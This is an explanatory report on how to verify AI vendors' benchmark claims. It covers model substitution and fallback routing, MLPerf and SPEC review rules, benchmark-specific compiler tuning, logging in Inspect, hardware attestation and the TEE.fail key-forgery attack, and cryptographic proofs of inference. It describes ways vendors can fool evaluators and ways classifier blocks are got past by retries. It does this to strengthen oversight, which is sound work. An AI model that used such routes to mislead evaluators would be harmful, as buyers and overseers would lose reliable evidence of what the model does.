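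For a closed model, Gao and colleagues suggest using the same endpoint on an earlier date as the reference. A tester could save ten answers to each of 25 prompts before launch, collect new answers under the same settings after the release, and run the test on the two sets. This could have shown, without OpenAI's weights, that the o3 on sale was not the o3 that ARC Prize had tested. The tester would need to save the full answers, not just the scores.

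An auditor can also compare different routes to the same model, such as the vendor's own API and a cloud company's platform. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that put stray foreign characters into answers from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 on August 25–28, 2025, and from Sonnet 4 between August 25 and September 2. The fault did not affect third-party platforms. Comparing routes that week, or comparing that week with the one before, might have revealed the problem, but it would have taken a large sample because only some answers were corrupted.

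If a model's answers differ between two dates or access routes, something has changed, but the difference doesn't show which version is genuine or whether the cause is new weights, a new system prompt or a stricter classifier. A match is even weaker evidence, because the answers will also match if the vendor serves the same substitute everywhere. When a vendor runs a benchmark on its own machines, as Anthropic did for most of its Mythos 5 scores, outsiders have no answers to compare unless the vendor publishes them.

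## MLPerf and SPEC: how the computer industry checks tests that vendors run themselves

Chip and server makers also run many of their industry's benchmarks themselves, and buyers still use the results to choose equipment. MLPerf measures how fast AI hardware trains and runs models, and SPEC CPU measures processors. For both, the vendor must publish how it got a score, and an industry body can reject the result or attach a warning to it.

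MLCommons, the nonprofit association behind MLPerf, reports over 90,000 results so far (MLCommons, 2026). Its more than 125 member organisations include chipmakers whose products it tests, and vendors also help to write the tests. According to MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026), staff from NVIDIA and the company Krai led the work on a text-to-video test for the April 2026 round, and staff from Dell and AMD created another test. MLCommons is therefore much less independent of the vendors than ARC Prize is, and MLPerf relies on rival vendors to watch one another.

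### One submission, from the rules to publication

MLCommons published its latest training round, v6.1, on November 16, 2026. NVIDIA's announcement, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), reports that 256 of the company's new Vera Rubin chips completed the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark in 16 minutes and 1,024 of them took about four.

Training times are comparable only if everyone trains to the same standard. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* lists a dataset and a quality target for each benchmark. In an earlier round, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had to reach a log perplexity of 5.6, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The clock stops when the model reaches the target. The vendor repeats the run a set number of times, discards the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest. Even so, MLCommons estimates that most results can vary by about 5% either way.

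MLPerf also has inference tests, which measure how fast a system runs a trained model. Vendors in the Closed division must use the same model as the reference version, while those in the Open division may use a different model or retrain it. Closed entries may use lower-precision weights, but only if they meet an accuracy target. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* gives the target for one image-recognition model as 99% of its full-precision accuracy of 76.46%, so a lower-precision copy must score at least 75.7%.

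The accuracy run and the speed run are separate, so a dishonest vendor could use the proper model in the first and one that needs less compute in the second. For many tasks, MLCommons therefore requires a compliance test that records a sample of the answers during a speed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run. Of all MLPerf's rules, this comes closest to a check for model substitution. However, under MLCommons' submission rules as of May 2024, the language model GPT-J and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL had no required compliance tests.

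The same rules require each company to submit its code, the scripts that set up and start the test, a description of the hardware and software, and the full result logs. Half an hour after the deadline, all submitters receive a summary of the results. They then spend about three weeks reviewing one another's work, and every company must review at least one other submission. An objection has to cite the lines of code and the rule they break.

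The company can accept the objection and repair its code, or dispute it. If the review committee rejects the repair, it can ask for the submission to move to the Open division or be withdrawn. The committee may waive errors that are worth less than 2% of performance or too minor to affect the ranking, if the company promises to correct them next time.

Competitors make up much of this committee, and each submitting company has one vote, which it may cast even on its own submission. MLCommons calls this a "balance of interests" and relies on it instead of banning conflicts of interest. The balance depends on who takes part. In the November round, by Koparkar's count, 20 organisations submitted results on NVIDIA hardware, and most of them sell or rent out NVIDIA's chips. They compete with one another, but few would gain from a ruling that made those chips look slower. The committee's votes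 are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether this has ever affected a ruling.

MLCommons also audits submissions. According to its *MLPerf Audit Guidelines*, the auditor compares the machine with its description and has the company download the submitted code and run it again. The company must explain any hardware discrepancy in writing.

After publication, anyone can inspect the code and results. Any MLCommons member can still object to a result if correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four working-group chairs screen the objection, and if they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest. MLCommons keeps a public change log of results that it has modified or invalidated.

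Companies can also withdraw faulty results earlier, with no public trace. They have until the third week of the review to withdraw any result, and by then they have known their rivals' scores for weeks. They could therefore also remove results that are honest but disappointing. Vendors that tested private variants on Arena could similarly choose what the public saw.

MLCommons also cannot make anyone take part, so although peer review can establish that a result is genuine, vendors still decide which tests to enter. taekim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show* that Google entered none of its own TPU chips in the inference rounds of September 2025 and April 2026, and that AMD submitted no result for DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model in the April round. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) adds that NVIDIA, AMD and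 Intel chose such different models and configurations that their results were only partly comparable.

### A provisional result in NVIDIA's own post

MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark, which gives it some control over what vendors write in their announcements. If a company runs the test without submitting the result for review, the *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require it to disclose that the result is unverified.

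In NVIDIA's November post, for example, Koparkar reports that Vera Rubin delivers more than ten times as much work per watt as the previous system when it runs the open model Kimi K3. The post calls this result provisional, and the note under the chart says it is "pending MLCommons Association verification". MLCommons had already verified the result for the older system.

The note also contains enough detail to check the arithmetic. Vera Rubin produced 41,414 tokens per second on 100.89 kilowatts, or about 410 per kilowatt. The older system produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts, or about 37 per kilowatt, so the ratio is roughly 11. But each user of the older system got 56.2 tokens per second, compared with 50.4 on Vera Rubin. Systems can usually serve more users when each gets a slower answer, so the gap would probably be a little smaller at equal speeds.

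In July, the cloud company CoreWeave made an even finer distinction. In its announcement of a DeepSeek-R1 result, CoreWeave (2026) marked the total of 441,740 tokens per second as verified and the 6,496 per chip, which looks like the total divided by 68 chips, as unverified. Few AI companies label the scores in their launch tables this carefully.

### SPEC and the Intel compiler

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, publishes results that hardware companies produce themselves. One report from December 2025 names the server maker xFusion as both the tester and the sponsor (SPEC, 2025). It gives the dates when customers could get the hardware (May 2025) and the software (April 2024), and lists every run. One test took 331, 332 and 332 seconds in its three runs, and the median counts. A second report from that month identifies the compiler version and the firmware, and shows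 that the tester had set the machine to favour performance over saving power (SPEC, 2025).

The compiler matters because it translates a program's source code into instructions for the processor, and a better translation runs faster. In February 2024 SPEC ruled that Intel's oneAPI compiler had an optimisation aimed at a single program in the suite. The program converts XML documents and appears in two versions, 523.xalancbmk_r and 623.xalancbmk_s. SPEC wrote, in a note quoted by Tom's Hardware, that the compiler improved their performance "using a priori knowledge", meaning facts about the test that would not be available for a customer's program.

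SPEC attached the note to every affected result. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) counted more than 2,000 and reported that SPEC no longer considered the optimisation acceptable. A day later, ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* raised the count to over 2,500, and Tom's Hardware put it above 2,600. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* treats the results as invalid, although SPEC left them in its database with the note.

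How much could one program distort the whole score? SPEC combines the ten programs in its main integer suite with a geometric mean, so doubling the speed of one raises the total by a factor of

2^(1/10) ≈ 1.07,

or about 7%. A 50% improvement on that program would add about 4%. Either could reverse the order of two similar servers, and a buyer who looked only at the total would have no reason to suspect anything.

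The companies that ran the tests may not have known about the optimisation, since Intel supplied the compiler. SPEC could still identify their results because it required every tester to name the compiler used. Without that rule, it would have had to ask each company, sometimes years later. The case is weaker evidence that scrutiny by rivals is useful, because SPEC did not say in its note how the optimisation was discovered. Review before publication had evidently missed it thousands of times.

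### Which rules would work for language models

MLPerf's accuracy target is hard to apply to language-model benchmarks. Everyone in the Closed division runs the same model, so MLCommons knows in advance how accurate the answers should be, and a substitute that needs less compute would probably miss the target. Language-model benchmarks measure accuracy, so there is no known value to check the result against, and a vendor that secretly substituted a stronger model would get a higher score.

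The target does work for companies that host open models, because the official weights provide a reference. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which covers six open models, 24 of 103 commercial endpoints scored significantly below the reference. With the usual 95% confidence intervals, about three would have done so by chance alone. Like a failed text audit, a shortfall does not prove substitution.

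The rules on availability would transfer much more easily. MLPerf sorts every result by whether customers can get the product, and most of the disputed language-model scores would fit its categories:

| MLPerf category | Condition | Language-model equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Customers can buy or rent it without special approval | Claude Fable 5 with its fallback |
| Preview | The vendor commits to offering it by a deadline, with equal or better performance | o3-preview, if OpenAI had accepted a deadline |
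| Research, development or internal | Meets neither condition | Claude Mythos 5 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick |

A vendor with a Preview result must submit the finished product in the next round, or in the first round after 140 days if that is later. If the vendor doesn't, or if the product is slower than promised, MLCommons marks the earlier result invalid. Under such a rule, ARC Prize would have had to invalidate o3's 75.7% from December 2024, because the released model's best official score was 53%. Arena now has a similar rule with a two-week deadline. A benchmark builder could adopt such a rule without seeing any weights, but would need a way to test the released model under the same conditions.

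Vendors can disclose their settings with very little effort. A version of SPEC's report for language models would list the model ID, the date, the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, and what happened to blocked requests, including the fallback rate. Anthropic already publishes most of this for some tests. On a fixed form, an omission shows up as an empty field, while a reader of a long system card may never notice it.

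MLPerf already accepts some private software, and its method could also be used for secret weights. In the Preview and research categories, a company may keep a program private if it supplies a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is altered. An AI company could publish a checksum of the weights it tested. Customers couldn't verify it, but an auditor with access to the company's servers could later check whether the model on sale was the same one. The checksum would not reveal a change in the surrounding service, such as the new classifier that Anthropic put in front of Fable 5 in July 2026.

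Review by competitors would only partly work for AI benchmarks. MLPerf's reviewers can see the whole task because knowing it usually gives a chipmaker little unfair advantage (the Intel compiler is the exception). If a benchmark's questions are private, the same kind of review would give them to the companies that most want to train on them. OpenAI's rivals could not have inspected its FrontierMath run without seeing the problems.

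Public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench don't have that problem. Rivals could examine the harness and the logs, and check which model answered each request. The vendor might object that competitors could use the thousands of answers in its logs to distill its model. It could remove the answers and leave the model names, settings and scores. Rivals could still calculate a fallback rate from those, but they couldn't check the grading.

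Random variation also makes MLCommons' 5% threshold hard to apply. For a score of 50% on 200 tasks, the threshold would be 2.5 points, which is less than the standard error. MLPerf's reviewers rely less on the score because they can find a breach in the code and measure the effect of fixing it. For a language model, reviewers could search the logs for answers from another model, exclude them and recalculate the score. This would work even if the effect were too small to notice in a rerun.

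Hardware results go out of date too. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* attributes gains of up to 60% between the April and September 2026 inference rounds to new software. The older results remain valid for the versions that companies submitted, and anyone with the hardware can reinstall them. Customers usually can't go back to an earlier version of a hosted language model, so its score needs an expiry date or regular retesting. Vendors would also have to report changes they now often make without notice.

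MLPerf is moving towards hosted services. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* presents a test that can measure any system with an API, from a company's own servers to a commercial cloud service, and vendors can submit results at any time instead of twice a year. MLCommons kept peer review and audits, so these are compatible with frequent updates. The first tests used open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, whose correct accuracy can be established. MLCommons could easily add speed tests of closed models, but verifying which model the vendor ran would be as hard as before.

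Penalties are the hardest part of this system to reproduce for language-model benchmarks. A chipmaker that breaks MLPerf's rules can lose its result and the right to call it verified, and the same reviewers will check its submission in the next round. The questions in a public language-model benchmark are usually freely available, so a vendor can run them without anyone's permission. After the Maverick affair, Arena could change its own leaderboard but could not make Meta change the rating in its launch post.

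Builders with private questions have more leverage, since they can refuse to test a company's next model. Epoch had less leverage over OpenAI, because OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems it had commissioned. Any builder could try MLCommons' method of registering the benchmark's name and requiring the word "unverified" beside a score that no one but the vendor has checked. The builder would also have to offer a review that vendors could pass before launch day, and few builders have the staff for that.

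## Independent runs, logs and proof of which model answered

Outside runs can check a vendor's own scores, but the vendor sets the terms of access, and a tester may find them unacceptable. ARC Prize refused to test Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic launched it in June 2026, because testing would have left its private puzzles on Anthropic's servers for a month. When an outside run does go ahead, the tester needs a log to know which model answered, and the log is only as reliable as the information the vendor sends back.

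### Private questions and a 30-day rule

Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule also covered other companies' cloud platforms, so ARC Prize could not avoid it by changing hosts. Anthropic wanted to use the data to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. But it could keep content it had flagged for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article in The Batch.

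ARC Prize requires a zero data retention agreement from every company whose model it tests, which means the company may not store the prompts or answers. It admits that some of its semi-private puzzles may still leak over time, because it has to send them to outside servers. To limit the damage, it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private puzzles, since a narrowing gap can mean that models have learned the semi-private ones. This check is weak for ARC-AGI-2 because its two sets are about equally hard, which leaves hardly any gap to narrow.

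Outsiders can't verify a vendor's promise not to store data or its promise not to train on it. But if the vendor keeps nothing, no employee, hacker or court order can expose the questions later. ARC Prize's refusal was therefore reasonable, though it left the public without its independent score at launch.

Artificial Analysis, by contrast, ran Fable 5 on its full index before the launch, including AA-Omniscience, whose questions are private. It is unclear whether the retention rule already applied to that early access. Private tests now make up 60% of the index by weight, so Artificial Analysis would have to leave out most of the index to keep their questions from a vendor.

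Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement in September after complaints from business customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until a new system was ready. The Batch's article adds that the exemption also covered Fable 5.

ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The entry is dated June 9, launch day, but ARC Prize was still declining to test the model after that, so it must have run the test later. The September exemption is the most likely explanation, although Anthropic could have made a private arrangement earlier. The table doesn't show which version of the classifiers was in place during the test. The version probably doesn't matter for coloured-grid puzzles, but it would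 for a coding test.

Anthropic's new system will keep the data for 30 days in cloud storage that the customer controls. OpenAI has a similar plan, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's software would send the company only a narrow safety signal. For a benchmark builder, this is better than having the vendor store the data. But the vendor's software still has to read the questions to monitor them, and when the two companies announced their plans, neither explained how it would monitor the questions without gaining access to their content.

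### Time, money and settings

Before a launch, testers have only as much time as the vendor allows. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) discloses that the model was tested on ARC-AGI-3 at high reasoning effort but not at the maximum, because the testing window was too short. The published score of 30.16% may therefore understate what the model could do. Artificial Analysis also depended on Anthropic for its launch-day score of Fable 5, and says it "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation". It chose the tests and published the fallback rate, but it had to measure the endpoint Anthropic provided, which had the same fallback to Opus 4.8 that customers had.

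Cost limits what testers can repeat. ARC Prize caps spending at $10,000 per run and uses a single run, so it can't average out chance variation. Claude Opus 4.8's run on 55 ARC-AGI-3 games exceeded the cap, at more than $180 per game, and scored 1.5%. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a maximum cost per game in response, and also new standard instructions for the models. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, which would have cost an estimated $40,000, so the older and newer scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's test of open Erdős problems is more expensive, with a total budget of $20,400 per model.

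Vendors can also dispute the settings an independent tester chooses. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to ARC Prize's low score for GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available between requests, and the other compressed long conversations so that the model could continue. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any API customer can use, but not a harness built for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as accepting differences between vendors "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

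ARC Prize now has two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a standard one that is the same for every vendor and one that uses the vendor's own tools for managing long conversations. Its policy is to label each result clearly. But the only score its overview table lists for the GPT-6 family is 99.95%, which evidently comes from the second harness, since GPT-6 Astra scored far lower with the standard one. So an independent organisation can publish an accurate score that is hard to interpret without consulting a second page.

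ARC Prize accepts donations and computing credits from AI companies. It discloses them, gives donors no access to private questions, and excludes staff and board members from decisions about any company in which they have an interest. These rules are sensible for a small nonprofit, but ARC Prize still needs a company's cooperation to test a model before launch.

Some proposals would reduce that dependence. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests having third parties run every benchmark a company reports at a model's release. These testers would have no dominant funder and no company representatives on their boards. Under *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, the companies would pay into a common fund, starting with the members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This would make it harder for one company to punish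 a tester for a bad score, but the industry would still fund its own testing.

Publicly funded testing avoids that problem. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme covers vision language models first, so it will not soon replace the coding and science scores in launch tables.

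### How Inspect records a handoff

UK AISI's Inspect software records the name of the model behind each answer. If a fallback occurred, it also records which model the tester requested, which model replaced it, and how many requests the replacement handled, and it marks where in the conversation the switch happened.

Inspect also logs the later requests that Anthropic sends straight to the fallback model, but with an empty list of handoffs because no model declined them. A tester can so distinguish requests that a classifier blocked from those that followed a blocked one. This would have been useful for Mercor's July run of Fable 5, in which a few flagged requests may have moved many long debugging tasks to Opus 4.8.

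Because Inspect also totals the fallbacks for each task, the tester can calculate a strict score from the same run as the blended one.

The totals can mislead because they include fallbacks by any model used in the task, such as a helper agent or the grader. If Fable 5 did all the work but a fallback model answered a grading request, the task still appears as assisted. The log lists the requested model, so a tester can distinguish fallbacks during the test from fallbacks during grading when the grader is a different model. If the same model did both, the tester has to check the individual calls.

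The score also depends on the access route, because Inspect can use the fallback only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, it ignores the setting and displays a warning, so the same command can produce a blended score on one route and a score full of refusals on another. When a fallback succeeds, Anthropic's API also omits the reason for the original refusal, so the tester knows that Opus 4.8 answered but not whether the biology or the cybersecurity classifier caused the refusal.

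Even the strict score depends on the harness. With the fallback off, some of Inspect's agents try a refused request again before they give up. One agent makes three further attempts by default and another makes none. Suppose that a classifier flags a borderline request half the time, independently on each attempt. Without retries the request fails 50% of the time, and with three retries it fails only

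0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

of the time. A tester can instead have Inspect report refusals as errors, though unless the tester changes another setting, the first one stops the whole run.

All these records rely on what the vendor's API returns. If Anthropic sends Opus 4.8's name with an answer, Inspect stores that name. The safeguard that covertly weakened Fable 5's answers in June would not have appeared in the log.

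### A minimum report

A log is too long for a launch table, but a few facts from it would have prevented most of the confusion in the cases from 2024 to 2026:

| Field | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Exact snapshot or model ID | Readers credit the released o3 with the preview's score |
| Dates of the run | A score from before a classifier change looks current |
| Access route and account status | Nobody can tell whether a blocked request led to a refusal or to another model |
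| Safeguards on or off, and any fallback model | Readers confuse Mythos 5.1's 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with Fable 5.1's 55.8% |
| Fallback rate, by task and by request | A second model appears to have done 72% of the work, or under 1% |
| Blended and strict scores from the same run | Fable 5 appears to know almost all of GPQA Diamond, or little more than half |

The report also needs to name the organisation that ran the test and give the other settings that a SPEC-style form would list. For a model without a fallback, one line can replace most of the table.

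Published guidance is more general. NIST released a draft on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts as choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and meant for both vendors and outside testers. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July with the backing of nine countries and the European Union. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers an outside tester's independence, access to the model and freedom to publish.

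*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says disclosure should let readers assess an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it. Readers can't make that assessment if a score combines answers from the requested model and a fallback model without reporting how often the fallback answered. If the score came from a private endpoint that has since closed, other evaluators can't repeat the test, however many settings the vendor lists.

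A fixed form may not suit every test. UK AISI reports that participants in a discussion of third-party evaluation saw a use for report templates but left open how flexible they should be, given the range of tests. This concern is fair for a study in which people try to misuse a model, but weaker for ordinary benchmarks, because nearly every run has a date, a model ID and a rule for blocked requests.

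### Attestation by secure hardware

A report can be complete and still be false. Attestation replaces some of the trust in the vendor with trust in a chipmaker. The chipmaker puts a secret signing key inside each processor and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signatures. An audit could then work as follows:

1. Before the test, the vendor publishes a checksum of the model's weights, also called a hash.
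2. The secure processor starts, calculates hashes of the software it loads, and keeps them where the machine's operator can't edit them. That software calculates the hash of the weights before it uses them.
3. The auditor sends a random number. The processor signs it together with the hashes and a fresh public key. The random number prevents the vendor from replaying an old certificate.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and the hashes against the published ones.
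5. The secure machine signs each answer with the private half of the fresh key, which never leaves it. The auditor can then tie every answer to the machine and weights in the certificate.

The auditor doesn't need to see the weights, but somebody has to inspect the serving software, because a program could report the right hash and then forward the question to another model.

In 2024, Phala Network, a company that sells secure computing, measured how much the protected system slows down NVIDIA's H100 chips. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical language-model requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of it came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the graphics chip. The tests don't show how much the largest closed models would slow down, because those models run on many chips at once, and every chip and connection would need to be inside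 the protected system.

Secure hardware is also vulnerable to whoever has physical access to it, here the vendor. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing under $1,000, they read data passing between a processor and its memory and extracted signing keys from Intel's and AMD's secure systems. They could then forge certificates, including ones that made NVIDIA's protection appear active when it was not. A large vendor would risk a great deal by doing this for a few benchmark points, but a determined owner of the machine can forge an attestation.

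### Cryptographic proof of an answer

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights turn this prompt into this answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

It may seem odd that checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. A language model consists largely of matrix multiplications. Suppose that a vendor multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and reports the result C. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. A verifier can instead choose a random list of numbers, r, and check whether

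A(Br) = Cr.

This takes about 3n² multiplications, which for n = 4,096 is 50 million instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p, a wrong C has at most a 1/p chance of passing. Proof systems extend such random checks to the whole model and add encryption so that the verifier doesn't need A or B.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, 2024) reported that its system took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. A run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 can involve up to 99,000 requests, and proving that many one after another at that speed would take almost three years. This figure is only illustrative, because newer proof systems may be faster and the leading models are much larger.

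Proving a random sample would be far more practical. The vendor would first commit to every answer and to the weights it claims to have used. The auditor would then choose which answers the vendor has to prove. If another model produced 8% of the answers, the chance that 30 random checks include at least one of them is

1 − 0.92³⁰ ≈ 92%.

Thirty proofs at 15 minutes each take seven and a half hours. A text audit of 200 answers can miss a similar substitute at that rate, while a proof would expose a substitution in any answer it covered. However, the vendor would have to run the model in a form that the proof system can reproduce exactly. Such systems use whole-number arithmetic, which can round differently from an ordinary server.

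### What a proof leaves open

Proof that weights with a certain hash answered every question in a benchmark doesn't show whether the same weights answer customers' requests on the public endpoint. The vendor could run the benchmark on attested machines and route customers' requests to others, or release a different version later, as OpenAI did with o3. The proof also doesn't show how many unpublished runs came before the published one, or whether the vendor had already seen the questions.

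Customers would need to check the hash themselves to connect the score to the product. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses a similar check to protect privacy. An Apple device encrypts a request only for servers whose software appears in a public log. An AI vendor could list the hash behind each benchmark score and let customers' software reject any answer from a machine with a different hash.

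Such a system would have to allow for fallbacks. If the attested software included the classifier and both models, each answer could come with a signed record of which model produced it. Customers could then check more than the weights, including whether the classifier had changed since the benchmark run. Vendors may not want to freeze or publish that much of a service they adjust every few weeks.

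### Auditors and advertising law

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and does not clearly cover benchmark claims. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. An auditor of internal controls might ask how a company checks the scores it publishes, but nothing announced so far requires auditors to rerun a benchmark or trace which model answered.

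Illinois goes further and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Like the laws in California and New York, its law is about safety, so an audit would probably cover a benchmark score only if the company used it as evidence about a dangerous capability. That could include a cybersecurity score that actually measured a fallback model, but probably not a coding score in a launch post. California also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which could cover some of the safety results in a system card.

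The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly covers evidence about risk and does not call for evaluators to certify the scores in a company's advertising. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluating their most capable models for systemic risks and, in many cases, to giving independent evaluators appropriate access. An evaluator with that access could compare a model with and without its safeguards, which outsiders could not do for Fable 5.

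Consumer-protection law applies to advertising, and some past cases resemble this problem. Buyers of early Pentium 4 computers accused Intel of manipulating benchmarks to make the processor look faster. Intel settled in 2014 without admitting wrongdoing and offered each eligible buyer $15. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, and its order barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

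No court or regulator appears to have ruled that a language model's benchmark score was false advertising because another model produced the answers. Meta's rating for the experimental Maverick would be a difficult test case because the words "experimental chat version" appeared beside the number. A regulator would have to argue that ordinary readers still thought the rating belonged to the model they could download, and that it influenced their choice. A hidden substitution would be easier to challenge legally, but someone would first have to find the evidence, which is usually on the vendor's servers.
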